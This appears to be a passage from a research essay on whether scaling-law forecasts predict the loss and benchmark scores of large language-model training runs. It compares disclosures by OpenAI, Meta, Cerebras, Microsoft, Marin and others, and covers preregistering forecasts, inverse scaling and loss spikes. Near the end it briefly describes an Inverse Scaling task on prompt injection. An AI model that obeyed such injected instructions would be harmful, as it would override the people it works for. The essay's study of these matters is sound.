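One excellent graph therefore means little unless the reader knows how many graphs the developer could have chosen from. Compare this method with a much better one, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer names one benchmark in advance, the better method has a 10% chance of forecasting the score to within a quarter of a point, and the poorer method has a 2.5% chance. If the developer picks the best of 40 forecasts afterwards, the chances rise to 98% and 64%, so the graph hardly helps a reader tell the methods apart.

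In practice, errors on different benchmarks are correlated. If the forecast loss is too high, most of the forecast scores will be too low, so a developer gains less by choosing which ones to publish. The gain can still be large. In the OLMo 2 forecasts by Bhagia and colleagues, the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.6 to 10.4 points and averaged 3.8. If the researchers had published only the MMLU result, readers would have seen only the 0.6-point error. OpenAI published a forecast for 23 coding problems and Meta published one graph for ARC Challenge, but neither disclosed how many benchmarks it had tried to forecast.

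### Selecting runs

Developers can also leave failed forecasts unpublished. Suppose a developer's loss forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 3%, and it publishes only those that miss by less than 1%. It will publish about a quarter of its forecasts, with an average miss of 0.5%, compared with 2.4% for all its forecasts.

Something similar can happen within a single project, because developers restart runs that go wrong. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model from the American company Arcee AI. The researchers write in their summary that the model completed training with no sudden jumps in loss, but near the end of the report they explain that their first few attempts failed. The model had begun to send too many tokens to a few of its specialized sub-networks, and the loss stopped improving. With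 little time left, they made six changes at once, so they don't know which solved the problem.

Sirovatka and colleagues call their two smaller models steps in a scaling ladder, but they give no forecast of the large model's loss. If they had made one, comparing it with only the successful run would have hidden the failures, which an engineer would want to know about. Arcee deserves credit for describing them. DeepMind similarly showed that *Gopher* departed from the trend set by smaller models. Outsiders can't tell how many such cases other developers have not disclosed.

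### Selecting the fit

Developers can also choose a formula after seeing which one predicts best. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compares two formulas fitted to the same 221 of DeepMind's runs, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, and uses them to predict the losses of larger models. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a formula that lets the trend curve. Both formulas are reasonable choices, and someone who had already seen the larger models' losses could report the smaller error without mentioning the alternative.

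*MAP-Neo* (2024) used small models to predict the loss of an open Chinese-English model with 7.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.07 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gave a flatter curve than the real one, so the developers proposed a new formula, whose prediction was close to the final training loss of 0.6591. The new formula may well suit their data better, since they attribute the steeper fall to the data's diversity and quality. But if they designed it after watching the large run's loss come down, the close match is partly a fit to that run rather than a forecast of it.

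More small runs would not settle which formula to use. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that experiments on small models alone can never establish that a result extends to a larger scale. Testing that requires training a model at the larger scale, and the test is much stronger if the developer commits to one formula before that run.

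### Loss forecasts from other developers

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published one of the longer extrapolations in its 2024 paper on DeepSeek LLM. It trained two models, with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens each. König and colleagues cite the paper as a success for small-scale experiments, because DeepSeek accurately predicted the larger model's performance from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. DeepSeek showed the match in a graph but did not give the predicted losses. As with GPT-4, an error too small to see on the graph could correspond to a large difference in compute. DeepSeek also published formulas for the best model size, number of tokens, learning rate and batch size, but not the constants of the loss curve.

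Baichuan, another Chinese company, extrapolated over a smaller range of compute than its model sizes suggest. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) fitted a power law with an irreducible loss to the results of models with 10 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. The fit was used to forecast the losses of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. The smallest model had about a thousandth as many parameters as these two, but training the 3-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOPs, so the two larger models used only about 6 and 11 times as much compute as the largest small run.

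Yang and colleagues report high accuracy and plot both large models next to the fitted curve, but they give no constants, predicted losses or errors. This makes it hard to judge the effect of a possible difference in training data. If every small model trained on the same trillion tokens, the curve shows how loss falls when only the model grows, but the large models also had 2.6 times as much text. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the Chinchilla law, a curve fitted to such runs would forecast a loss 1.3% too low for the smaller of the two large models and 0.8% too low for the larger. Errors of that size would be easy to miss on a graph that covers models from 10 million parameters upward.

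Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, disclosed far more. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, trained seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters on the Pile, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Using models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, they forecast the largest model's loss to within 0.5%. They released the models and their code, along with this formula:

*L* = (*C* / (5.984 × 10^22))^(−0.0737) + 0.5066

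They also published the compute and loss of the larger models, so readers can judge how good a 0.5% error is. The 13-billion-parameter model took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, only about 3.7 times as much as the 6.7-billion-parameter one. On this curve, a 0.5% error is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 10%. Assuming that the 13-billion-parameter model would do no better than the 6.7-billion-parameter one would have given an error of 8%, so the forecast was clearly useful.

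The forecast was probably also a little lucky. The formula gives a loss 1.0% too low for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% too high for the 2.7-billion-parameter one, and both errors are larger than the forecast's error for the largest model. A plain power law fitted to just those two models would have put the largest model's loss 2.6% too high. Dey and colleagues acknowledge this scatter and say they had trouble predicting the right training settings for larger models. They also disclose that they raised the batch size partway through the largest run.

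The developers made the forecast with a formula they describe only as similar to the one they published. This omission matters less than it would elsewhere because anyone can refit the smaller models and compare.

*Predict before you train* (2026), a particle physics paper, gives an even clearer report. The researchers fitted a scaling law to networks trained on physics data with up to 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute. They list the predicted and measured loss for all five. The largest error was 0.66% and the average was 0.26%. A company could publish the same information about a language model in a short table without revealing its data or architecture.

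### Ladders for choosing designs

Some developers describe their ladders in detail but never publish a forecast of the final loss. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) explains how the company built MAI-Base-1, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 962 billion parameters, of which about 35 billion are active (used for any one token). Microsoft trained the model on 30 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase, or about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOPs by the usual rule.

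Its ladder has eight sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters, and Microsoft uses it to decide which changes to adopt:

1. It trains the current design at several sizes, with a fixed number of tokens per active parameter, and fits *L* = *AC*^(−*α*) + *E*.
2. It trains the proposed design at several sizes in the same way.
3. For each new run, it calculates how much compute the current design would have needed to reach the same loss, and divides this by the compute the new run used. The result is the efficiency gain.
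4. It looks for gains that persist as the models grow. A change that it accepts becomes part of the baseline for the next round.

If the new run reaches loss *L*′ with compute *C*′, the efficiency gain is (*A*/(*L*′ − *E*))^(1/*α*) / *C*′. A gain of 1.3 means the current design would need 30% more compute to reach the same loss. In one test, Microsoft compared its layout, which puts experts in every other layer, with layouts that put them in every layer. The best of these had a gain of 1.03 measured in FLOPs but only 0.82 measured in training time, so Microsoft kept its own.

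Microsoft published neither the fitted constants nor the uncertainty of these gains, and small gains may be noise. Ajroldi and colleagues measured seed noise of 0.0027 in the loss. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' law, a change of that size in the loss of a 10^21-FLOP run alters the gain by about 3%. Picking the changes with the largest measured gains makes the problem worse. If a team tests 100 changes that have no real effect, and noise gives the measured gains a standard deviation of 3%, the best change will appear to save about 7.5% of the compute. A team that adopted the best changes and multiplied their gains together would expect a much better model than it got. Testing those changes again at larger sizes removes most of this bias, because the noise in the new runs is independent of the noise in the old ones.

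Microsoft AI also limits its freedom to pick benchmarks. It measures loss on nearly 40 private test sets and averages the results using fixed weights, with code making up half of the total. This makes it harder for people in the company to justify a change by pointing to the one test that improved, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements.

Microsoft published the loss curve of its main run, MAI-Base-1, over all 30 trillion tokens, but not the final loss that the ladder had led it to expect. It does disclose that most of its architecture tests used 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, while the main run used about 865. It also reports that, in an earlier generation, small models ranked two training mixes in the wrong order for a larger model.

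Magic, a small American company developing coding models, uses a quicker test, described in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). For each proposed change, it trains three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and keeps the change if the fitted power law suggests a benefit at scale. If the law includes an irreducible loss, it has three constants, so three runs are just enough to determine them and leave no data to check whether the formula fits. Magic partly makes up for this with larger trial runs every few weeks, at a tenth of the full scale.

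Magic gives losses for its current recipe at four scales, the largest using 1.63 × 10^24 FLOPs. Its curves were fitted to all four runs, so they don't forecast the largest one. But the table shows that loss fell by less per tenfold increase in compute as the runs got larger.

| Test text | From the second run to the third | From the third run to the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 8% | 4% |
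| Research papers | 11% | 6% |
| Worked math problems | 14% | 9% |

The slowdown may have occurred because loss was nearing its irreducible level, or because the largest run had a less suitable balance of model size and training data. Magic withholds the model sizes and token counts, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. A forecast of the fourth run from the other three would at least have shown whether the company expected the slowdown. Magic is unusually open, however, about its range of tests. It compares its recipe with other models across 167 domains, including subjects it gave low priority, such as local news.

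### What each developer disclosed

The table covers forecasts of the large run only. "Loss only" means that the developer published no benchmark forecast.

| Model | Forecast date shown | Target left out of the fit | Compute disclosed | Constants given | Numerical error given | All benchmark forecasts shown | Data public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | Yes | Relative only | No | No | No | No |
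| Baichuan 2 | No | Yes | Size and tokens | No | No | Loss only | No |
| Cerebras-GPT | No | Yes | Yes | For a similar fit | 0.5% | Loss only | Yes |
| DeepSeek LLM | No | Yes | Size and tokens | Not for loss | No | Loss only | No |
| Llama 3 405B | No | Yes | Yes | Only for the best number of tokens | No | No | No |
| MAI-Base-1 | No forecast | No forecast | Size and tokens | No | No forecast | No forecast | No |
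| Magic's largest run | No forecast | No | Yes | No | No forecast | No forecast | No |

All five developers that published a forecast say they left the target out of the fit, which is the most basic requirement. Cerebras used public data and reported its forecast error as a number, but it extrapolated by a factor of less than 4. OpenAI disclosed the least, although disclosure would have been most valuable for its forecast, which extrapolated GPT-4's loss by a factor of at least 10,000.

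### What happened to OpenAI's plan to register predictions

OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that it planned to register performance predictions across various capabilities before large training runs began, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

OpenAI's main reports on later models contain no such predictions. The system cards for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which document safety testing, give results for the trained models but not the scores OpenAI expected before training. In December 2023, OpenAI promised in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, to forecast how risks would develop so that safety measures would be ready in time. Neither that version nor the April 2025 revision includes a numerical forecast for a particular model. The losses OpenAI released in November 2026 for 13 of its base models are measurements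 and don't show what it had predicted.

OpenAI may have registered predictions privately, since its 2023 statement did not promise to publish them. Private predictions could still help the company make decisions, but they give outsiders no evidence of how accurate they were.

Other large developers have not supplied the missing information. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for informal forecasts of whether test results would improve before the next round of testing. These are internal checks over a period of months rather than public predictions for a new model. Google described scaling experiments in its 2023 report on PaLM 2 but withheld the model's size. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it described a method for carrying training settings from small models to large ones but did not include a benchmark forecast like the one it had shown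 for Llama 3.

### Do competition and safety justify the secrecy?

Developers have reasons to keep some of this private. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the secrecy around GPT-4 was mainly due to competition. Microsoft AI cites privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons for not listing all its data sets and suppliers.

As with GPT-4, competition is a plausible reason to withhold a loss curve's constants, but a weak reason to withhold the forecast's percentage error or the number of benchmarks the developer tried to forecast. Safety may justify withholding a detailed training recipe, which could help someone build a dangerous model, but the percentage error and the number of benchmarks would not help anyone do that.

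Timing is a more serious concern. If a company announced before training that its next model would be far better at, say, writing software, its rivals might speed up their own work. That would be bad for the company and perhaps for safety too. But it is a reason to delay publication, and a developer can prove when it made a forecast without showing it to anyone:

1. The developer writes a file with every forecast it intends to make, including the test conditions and the rule for measuring the error. It adds a long random string.
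2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a fingerprint of 64 characters. In practice, nobody can work backward from the fingerprint to the file or find a second file that matches it.
3. It publishes the fingerprint before training starts.
4. After releasing the model, it publishes the file. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and confirm that the forecasts haven't changed.

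The random string is necessary because forecasts are easy to guess. A benchmark score with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values, so a rival who knew the format of the file could hash each of them and see which one matched.

Publishing a hash of a forecast doesn't fully prevent selective reporting, because a developer could publish ten hashes and later reveal only the most accurate forecast, or none. Instead, an independent auditor could hold the forecast and report on a fixed date. The auditor could publish only the percentage errors and keep the absolute losses confidential, since those matter most to competitors. A hash could also reveal that a large run was about to begin, but a company could hide this by publishing one every month, whether or not it had a run planned.

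These measures would cost very little compared with a training run, so competition and safety are weak reasons for leaving no verifiable record, though they can justify withholding a recipe or sealing a forecast until release. Open projects such as Marin have less to protect and can publish their forecasts in full before a run ends.

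## What happened when forecasts were published before the run finished?

Marin is an open project that trains language models in public and posts loss forecasts for its large runs before they finish. David Hall and Percy Liang began it at Stanford University in 2024. Marin's forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model was within 0.2% of the final loss, and two later models ended within 1% of their targets. This is probably the best public evidence that developers can forecast loss, though all three runs used less compute than GPT-3.

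The team records its experiments as issues on GitHub, a code-sharing site that dates every comment and marks those edited later. It also streams measurements from large runs to a public website during training. Readers can therefore compare a dated forecast with the result, which they can't do for GPT-4 and Llama 3.

Marin says it shares its mistakes as well as its code and data. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* includes a test of maximal-update parametrization for scaling laws, which the team judged "not worth it" compared with its own rules of thumb. The list also includes an early attempt to predict the performance of Tootsie, the project's 8-billion-parameter model, but gives no conclusion for it.

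### The Delphi forecast

Marin trained Delphi, a family of dense models (which use all their parameters for every token), at compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. It fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and preregistered a forecast of the largest model's final loss. That model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast was off by less than 0.2%.

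Under Besiroglu and colleagues' law, a 0.2% error at this scale is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 11%. A forecast that the target would only match the best small run would have been off by about 19%.

Marin also writes that the forecast used "300× less compute than the training run itself". This figure almost certainly compares the target run with the largest run in the fit, not with the whole ladder. Marin held out its runs at 10^21 FLOPs and above, and Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a ladder model trained with 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, which is 333 times less than the target. Marin needed at least three models at that budget to fit an IsoFLOP curve, and three would have used about 1/110 of the target run's compute. The extrapolation ratio is therefore about 330, but the saving in total compute was smaller.

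The ladder covers only a hundredfold range of compute, so Marin extrapolated further than its small runs reached. Forecasts like this depend heavily on the few largest runs. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* applies the same idea to midtraining, a later stage with a different mix of text, and lets readers remove runs from the ladder. Removing the largest ones worsens the predictions for held-out runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs, and removing more makes the fit collapse.

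Some of Marin's 0.2% error may be due to luck. Ajroldi and colleagues measured seed noise of about 0.1% of the loss in a much smaller model, so a different seed could have made Marin's error noticeably larger or smaller. Marin released multiple seeds of its held-out models, which outsiders can use to measure the noise at sizes where developers seldom train a model twice.

### Keeping the recipe consistent

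Marin wrote rules that set the training configuration for any compute budget. The most important one for a long extrapolation concerns the learning rate. Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, pointed out that researchers had studied how to carry settings from small models to large ones, but not from short runs to long ones. A run's token horizon is the number of tokens it trains on, and Delphi's rule multiplies the learning rate by

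(*T*₀ / *T*)^0.3

where *T* is the token horizon and *T*₀ is 2.5 billion tokens. Ten times as many tokens halves the learning rate, before other parts of the rule adjust it for model size and batch size. For the ladder model with 7 billion tokens, the factor is 0.73. For the 25-billion-parameter model it is 0.19. If Marin had left this correction out, the largest run would have had a learning rate about five times higher than the rule prescribes, while many of the small runs would have been only slightly off.

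Other choices reduce the number of settings that need a rule. Delphi's optimizer, AdamH, keeps the overall size of each main weight matrix fixed at its starting value, so the recipe needs no weight decay. Warmup takes the first 10% of every run, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20%. Because warmup scales with the length of the run, the recipe avoids the overlong warmups of Kaplan and colleagues' small models.

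The recipe is for compute-optimal training. The largest Delphi model was trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, so its result does not show that the same law would work for the heavily over-trained models that many developers release.

### Benchmark forecasts from Delphi

Marin also made two-step forecasts for MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. The soft metric was the log-probability of each option for multiple-choice questions and the loss in bits per byte of text for written answers.

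Below about 10^21 FLOPs, Delphi models score near chance on these benchmarks even though their soft metrics improve steadily. The ladder stops at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, so it provides almost no data on how soft metrics convert into scores. Marin instead fitted the sigmoid for this conversion to other developers' models, whereas Meta had added only its own Llama 2 models. Marin's approach assumes that Delphi follows the same curve as models from several developers trained on different data, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* gives some reason to doubt that.

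The 0.2% error applies only to loss. Marin's model card gives no errors for the three benchmarks, but Marin released the data behind every graph in its longer article on Delphi, with a link to each run's log, so outsiders can check the projections. In the card, Marin calls only the loss forecast preregistered and describes the benchmark forecasts as the product of "the same process", so it is unclear whether Marin finalized them before it knew the scores.

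### A model that beat its forecast

In spring 2026, Marin moved from dense models to a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. It trained the model on 1 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as the largest Delphi run. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252, and the model finished below it. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the result was within 1% of the forecast, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

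Whether this counts as a success depends on the purpose of the forecast. An engineer who uses it to catch faults need not worry about a loss below the forecast, because a fault would normally raise the loss. As a test of forecasting, though, a loss 1% below the forecast is as much of an error as one 1% above it. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' law, lowering the loss by 1% at this scale takes about 75% more compute, so the model may have done as well as Marin expected from one trained with considerably more compute.

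A final loss below the forecast is worse for safety than one above it, because a developer that prepares safeguards for the model it expects could be unprepared for a more capable one. Praise for beating forecasts would also encourage developers to set them too high. It would be better to publish a range with each forecast and count a loss above or below that range as a miss.

Marin also used Delphi to estimate how much the new design improved on the dense recipe. Hall reports a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times and a realized speedup of 3.6 times on the chips Marin used. If the first figure means that a dense model would need 6.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss, Marin had to extend the Delphi curve to about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOPs, well beyond the largest dense model in the family. In that case, the estimated speedup is partly a forecast, and small errors in the curve could change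 it substantially.

Marin's next large model, Snowball, was a harder case in some ways. It has 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active, and *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) calls it the project's first over-trained mixture-of-experts model. It trained on 10 trillion tokens, or about 5,000 per active parameter. Marin changed the data mix partway through and increased the context length from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Snowball still finished within 1% of its loss target, and that neither it nor the 129-billion-parameter model had any loss spikes.

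### The 535-billion-parameter run

Marin's largest run began in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, the run took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, 25 times the compute of the largest Delphi model.

Dial writes that one of the run's main goals was to show that Marin could train large mixture-of-experts models stably and predictably. The two earlier models had trained without trouble, and a very different design would have needed a larger advantage to justify giving up that evidence. This makes sense for a team with one chance at a large run, but it also makes Marin's runs easier to forecast than those of a developer that changes its architecture more freely.

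Marin used the month before launch to look for problems that an ordinary ladder could miss. In one test, on a model trained with 9 × 10^18 FLOPs, the team raised the learning rate for the embeddings, then compared the largest spike in the embeddings' gradients (the signals that determine each adjustment) with their typical size.

| Embedding learning rate | Largest spike, relative to the median |
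|---|---|
| Normal | About 6 times |
| 1.2 times normal | About 60 times |
| 1.4 times normal | About 700 times |

The small run's loss looked fine at the normal learning rate, so nobody could have told from it that a slightly higher rate could make training unstable. Marin fixed this by changing how it trained the embeddings. The team also found that leaving out a penalty on very large output values made the loss blow up in over-trained runs. A ladder of compute-optimal runs might never have revealed that problem, which mattered because the 535-billion-parameter model was to be over-trained, at about 780 tokens per active parameter.

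The learning-rate rule had to stretch further as well. Marin had fitted a new one for its mixture-of-experts models:

learning rate = 0.0876 × tokens^(−0.346) × width^(−0.345) × √(tokens per batch)

Width is the number of values the network uses to represent each token. This formula gives the learning rate for the parameters that Marin trained with Adam, a standard optimizer. Marin multiplied that rate by 13/3 for most of the other parameters. The token exponent is close to Delphi's 0.3, but the difference changes the learning rate by a factor of 1.5 between 2.5 billion and 18 trillion tokens. Small runs of similar length would do little to help choose between the two exponents.

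Marin published a forecast of its 535 billion parameter model's final score on Paloma, a standard collection of text for measuring loss. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs the project's full-time engineers, reports in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that Marin based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. If "smaller" refers to compute, the largest of those runs used about 8 × 10^21 FLOPs.

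Open Athena calls the forecast "a lower bound on performance" because Marin planned to keep improving the model during the run. This weakens the test, since if the final loss is lower than forecast, readers cannot easily separate the effect of the improvements from an error in the scaling law. A higher loss would still mean that something went wrong with the run or the forecast.

During the run, Marin updated the data mix, later moved to a second phase of the mix, and twice increased the length of text the model could read at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. It also changed how the chips exchanged data about the experts. Measuring the result on Paloma keeps the test text the same throughout, whereas the training loss depends on the data mix and is lower when the mix contains more code. The new data still affects the model, so comparing the last measurement before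 the first data change with a forecast for that point in the run would be a cleaner test.

Marin used a different extrapolation from small runs to choose the data mix for its latest large run. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin sorted its text into 200 groups by topic and quality, trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures, and fitted a formula that estimates benchmark performance from each group's share. The Paloma forecast cannot test this choice because it covers only the loss from training on the chosen mixture. To test it, Marin would need to train at least two mixtures at a larger scale.

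In early September, about two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was "lining up with our predictions". Pretraining finished on November 5, nearly four weeks before the date Open Athena had announced. On November 9, Dial published the training-loss curve for all 18 trillion tokens. Hall's remark is encouraging, but it came before most of the learning-rate decay, and the forecast is for the final Paloma score.

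| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOPs) | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model | 25B | 25 | 10^23 | Within 0.2% of forecast |
| 129B model | 16B | 63 | 10^23 | Below forecast, by at most 1% |
| Snowball | 2B | 5,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Within 1% of target |
| 535B model | 23B | 780 | 2.5 × 10^24 | In line with forecast in early September |

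### What Marin's results say about closed developers' claims

Marin's results make the accuracy OpenAI claimed for its GPT-4 loss forecast more believable. Gadre and colleagues had already achieved errors of about 0.7% at extrapolation ratios similar to Delphi's, but they already knew the results of those runs. Marin had a smaller error on a forecast it had committed to in advance, and then stayed within 1% on two models with a different architecture. But OpenAI extrapolated about 30 times further than Marin did for Delphi, and no public forecast with a reported numerical error extrapolates that far.

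GPT-4 was also a larger run, taking about 200 times as much compute as the largest Delphi model and about eight times as much as Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, by Epoch AI's estimate. A fault that appears only in larger runs would not have affected any of Marin's three completed comparisons.

All of these forecasts come from the Marin team, which carried code and experience from each run to the next. That may be why the later runs went smoothly. Loss spikes in Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model had forced the team to change its settings mid-run. Another group could test whether the accuracy comes from the method or from Marin's experience with it by using the released Delphi recipe to register a forecast for a run on different data and hardware.

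## Where did the large run depart from the small ones?

A large run can behave differently from the small runs used to forecast it, even when nothing was wrong with those small runs. Benchmark trends have changed direction, training has become unstable after weeks of progress, and flaws in the data have done more harm in long runs than in short ones. A better set of small runs would have revealed some of these problems in advance, but not all. The errors behind Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size were different because they were in the small runs themselves.

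### Trends that change direction

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winners from 99 submissions. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. All 11 received third prizes, because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in real use.

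In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He takes the bet and wins $5. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the right answer is no. But the prompt begins with ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so a model could answer all ten correctly from the outcome alone.

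The smallest models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. At around 10^22 FLOPs, scores began to fall below chance, probably because the models had become good enough to pick up the misleading pattern. Wei, Kim and colleagues then tried the task on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). The largest PaLM model was trained with more than four times as much compute as any model in the contest.

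| PaLM model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Score with the contest's prompt | Score with an example of step-by-step reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.4 × 10^20 | 46.7% | 54.9% |
| 8B | 3.7 × 10^22 | 20.0% | 56.5% |
| 62B | 2.9 × 10^23 | 44.8% | 90.8% |
| 540B | 2.5 × 10^24 | 88.3% | 97.1% |

With the contest's prompt, extending a straight line through the two smallest models' scores (against the logarithm of compute) would give a forecast of about 0% for the largest model, which scored 88.3%. Adding the reasoning example removes the dip, but the forecast would still be too low, at 58% compared with an actual score of 97.1%.

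OpenAI found the same reversal with GPT-4. It published the scores only as a graph, which shows accuracy falling with size among the older models and GPT-4 close to 100%. McKenzie and colleagues note that it is unclear whether OpenAI tested the base model or a version tuned with human feedback, so scale may not fully explain the reversal. Most of the reasoning models tested in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) were nearly perfect on the task.

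Wei and colleagues found that as PaLM grew, its results fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, kept getting worse on four and improved throughout on one. They suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, and that small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do what the question asks. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. Even on the six tasks where results eventually rose, the largest model often did no better than the smallest.

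A forecast that larger models will do worse on a task applies to the prompt format it was based on. On Redefine, which gives familiar symbols new meanings, PaLM's score fell from 71.5% to 44.1% as the model grew, but with one solved example in the prompt, it rose from 64.8% to 69.1%.

A ladder that included the 62-billion-parameter model would have shown the upturn on Hindsight Neglect, though not how high the score would go. But that model used about a ninth of the target's compute, far more than most developers would use for a small run. The 8-billion-parameter model's score of 20% was also a warning, and it took much less compute to obtain. Guessing gives 50%, so a score of 20% means the model has learned a rule and is applying it in the wrong place. A forecaster has little reason to expect a model trained with 70 times as much compute to keep applying that rule.

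Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, which is more dangerous for a developer counting on further improvement. McKenzie and colleagues found this pattern in some models on Prompt Injection, a task where the prompt tells the model to ignore any later instructions and then includes one. The contest measured this task by the model's loss on the correct response, so extrapolating loss instead of accuracy would not have avoided the problem.

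### Scaling laws with bends

An ordinary power law cannot describe a trend that changes direction. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formula that joins several power laws smoothly together. With one bend, it is

*y* = *a* + *b* × *x*^(−*c*₀) × (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*)

Here *y* is the loss or error rate and *x* is compute, model size or data. The curve bends at *d*, and *f* sets how gradual the bend is. When *x* is well below *d*, the last factor is almost 1, which leaves a power law with exponent −*c*₀. When *x* is well above *d*, the exponent becomes −(*c*₀ + *c*₁), so the curve turns upward if *c*₁ is less than −*c*₀. Each further bend adds a factor with three more constants.

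Caballero and colleagues found that the formula extrapolated quite accurately, often with only a few bends. They also acknowledged that with enough bends it can fit any smooth curve in one variable, so a close fit is only weak evidence for the formula.

No formula can find a bend that the data don't reach. Suppose a ladder's largest run uses a hundredth of the compute at which a gradual bend occurs (*f* = 1), and the target uses a hundred times the compute at the bend. The extrapolation ratio is 10,000, as it was for GPT-4's loss. If *c*₁ is 0.05 and there is no irreducible loss, the bend lowers the loss as follows:

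- largest small run: 1.01^(−0.05), or 0.05% lower
- target run: 101^(−0.05), or 21% lower

The effect on the small run is about half the seed noise that Ajroldi and colleagues measured, so the developer couldn't detect it. If *c*₁ were −0.05, the effect on the small run would be just as hard to detect, but the target's loss would be 26% higher instead. A sharper bend would affect the small runs even less.

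More small runs would hardly help, because they would lie on the same straight part of the curve. The developer needs at least one run near the bend, and nobody knows in advance where the bend is. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) concludes that such extrapolations are inherently uncertain. A Bayesian forecast can express that uncertainty as a range, but until the data reach a bend, the width of the range depends mostly on how common the forecaster assumes bends are.

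Loss for a fixed training recipe has followed simple formulas across large increases in scale, as the GPT-4 and Delphi forecasts suggest. Benchmark scores seem more prone to large departures from the trend.

### Marin's loss spikes

Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025 on about 6.4 trillion tokens, mostly by scaling up the recipe for its 8-billion-parameter model. For about 70,000 steps the run went roughly as expected, although the loss jumped much more often than it had in the smaller model. The loss recovered each time, and the people the team consulted disagreed about whether the jumps mattered. By 80,000 steps the team could no longer prevent serious jumps.

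The team had already put a tighter limit on the gradients, limited unusually large changes to the parameters and skipped steps that looked dangerous. These measures softened the spikes without stopping them. The team then rebuilt the optimizer's record of recent steps, which helped for a few thousand steps, and tried a different optimizer, which also failed.

The team ended the loss spikes by adding QK-Norm to the model's attention mechanism. In attention, the model compares a list of numbers for each token, called its query, with lists for all the tokens it can look back at, called keys. If these numbers grow too large, small changes in them can abruptly shift the model's attention from one token to another. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys before the comparison. The team added it to the model saved at step 80,000 and repeated the warmup. The Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin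 32B* (2025) reports that the loss jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens. That is less than 0.5% of the text the model had already read.

Restarting the run may have helped a little, but earlier restarts without QK-Norm had failed, so the change to attention best explains the recovery.

A larger model in the ladder might not have revealed the problem. Marin had left out QK-Norm partly because its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both been stable without it. The team also notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and the team thinks better-tuned settings might also have prevented it.

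A ladder that deliberately pushed small models toward instability might have done better. In 2023, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that small models can develop the same kind of attention instability at high learning rates, and that QK-Norm prevents it there too. Marin later took a similar approach when it tested higher embedding learning rates before its 535-billion-parameter run.

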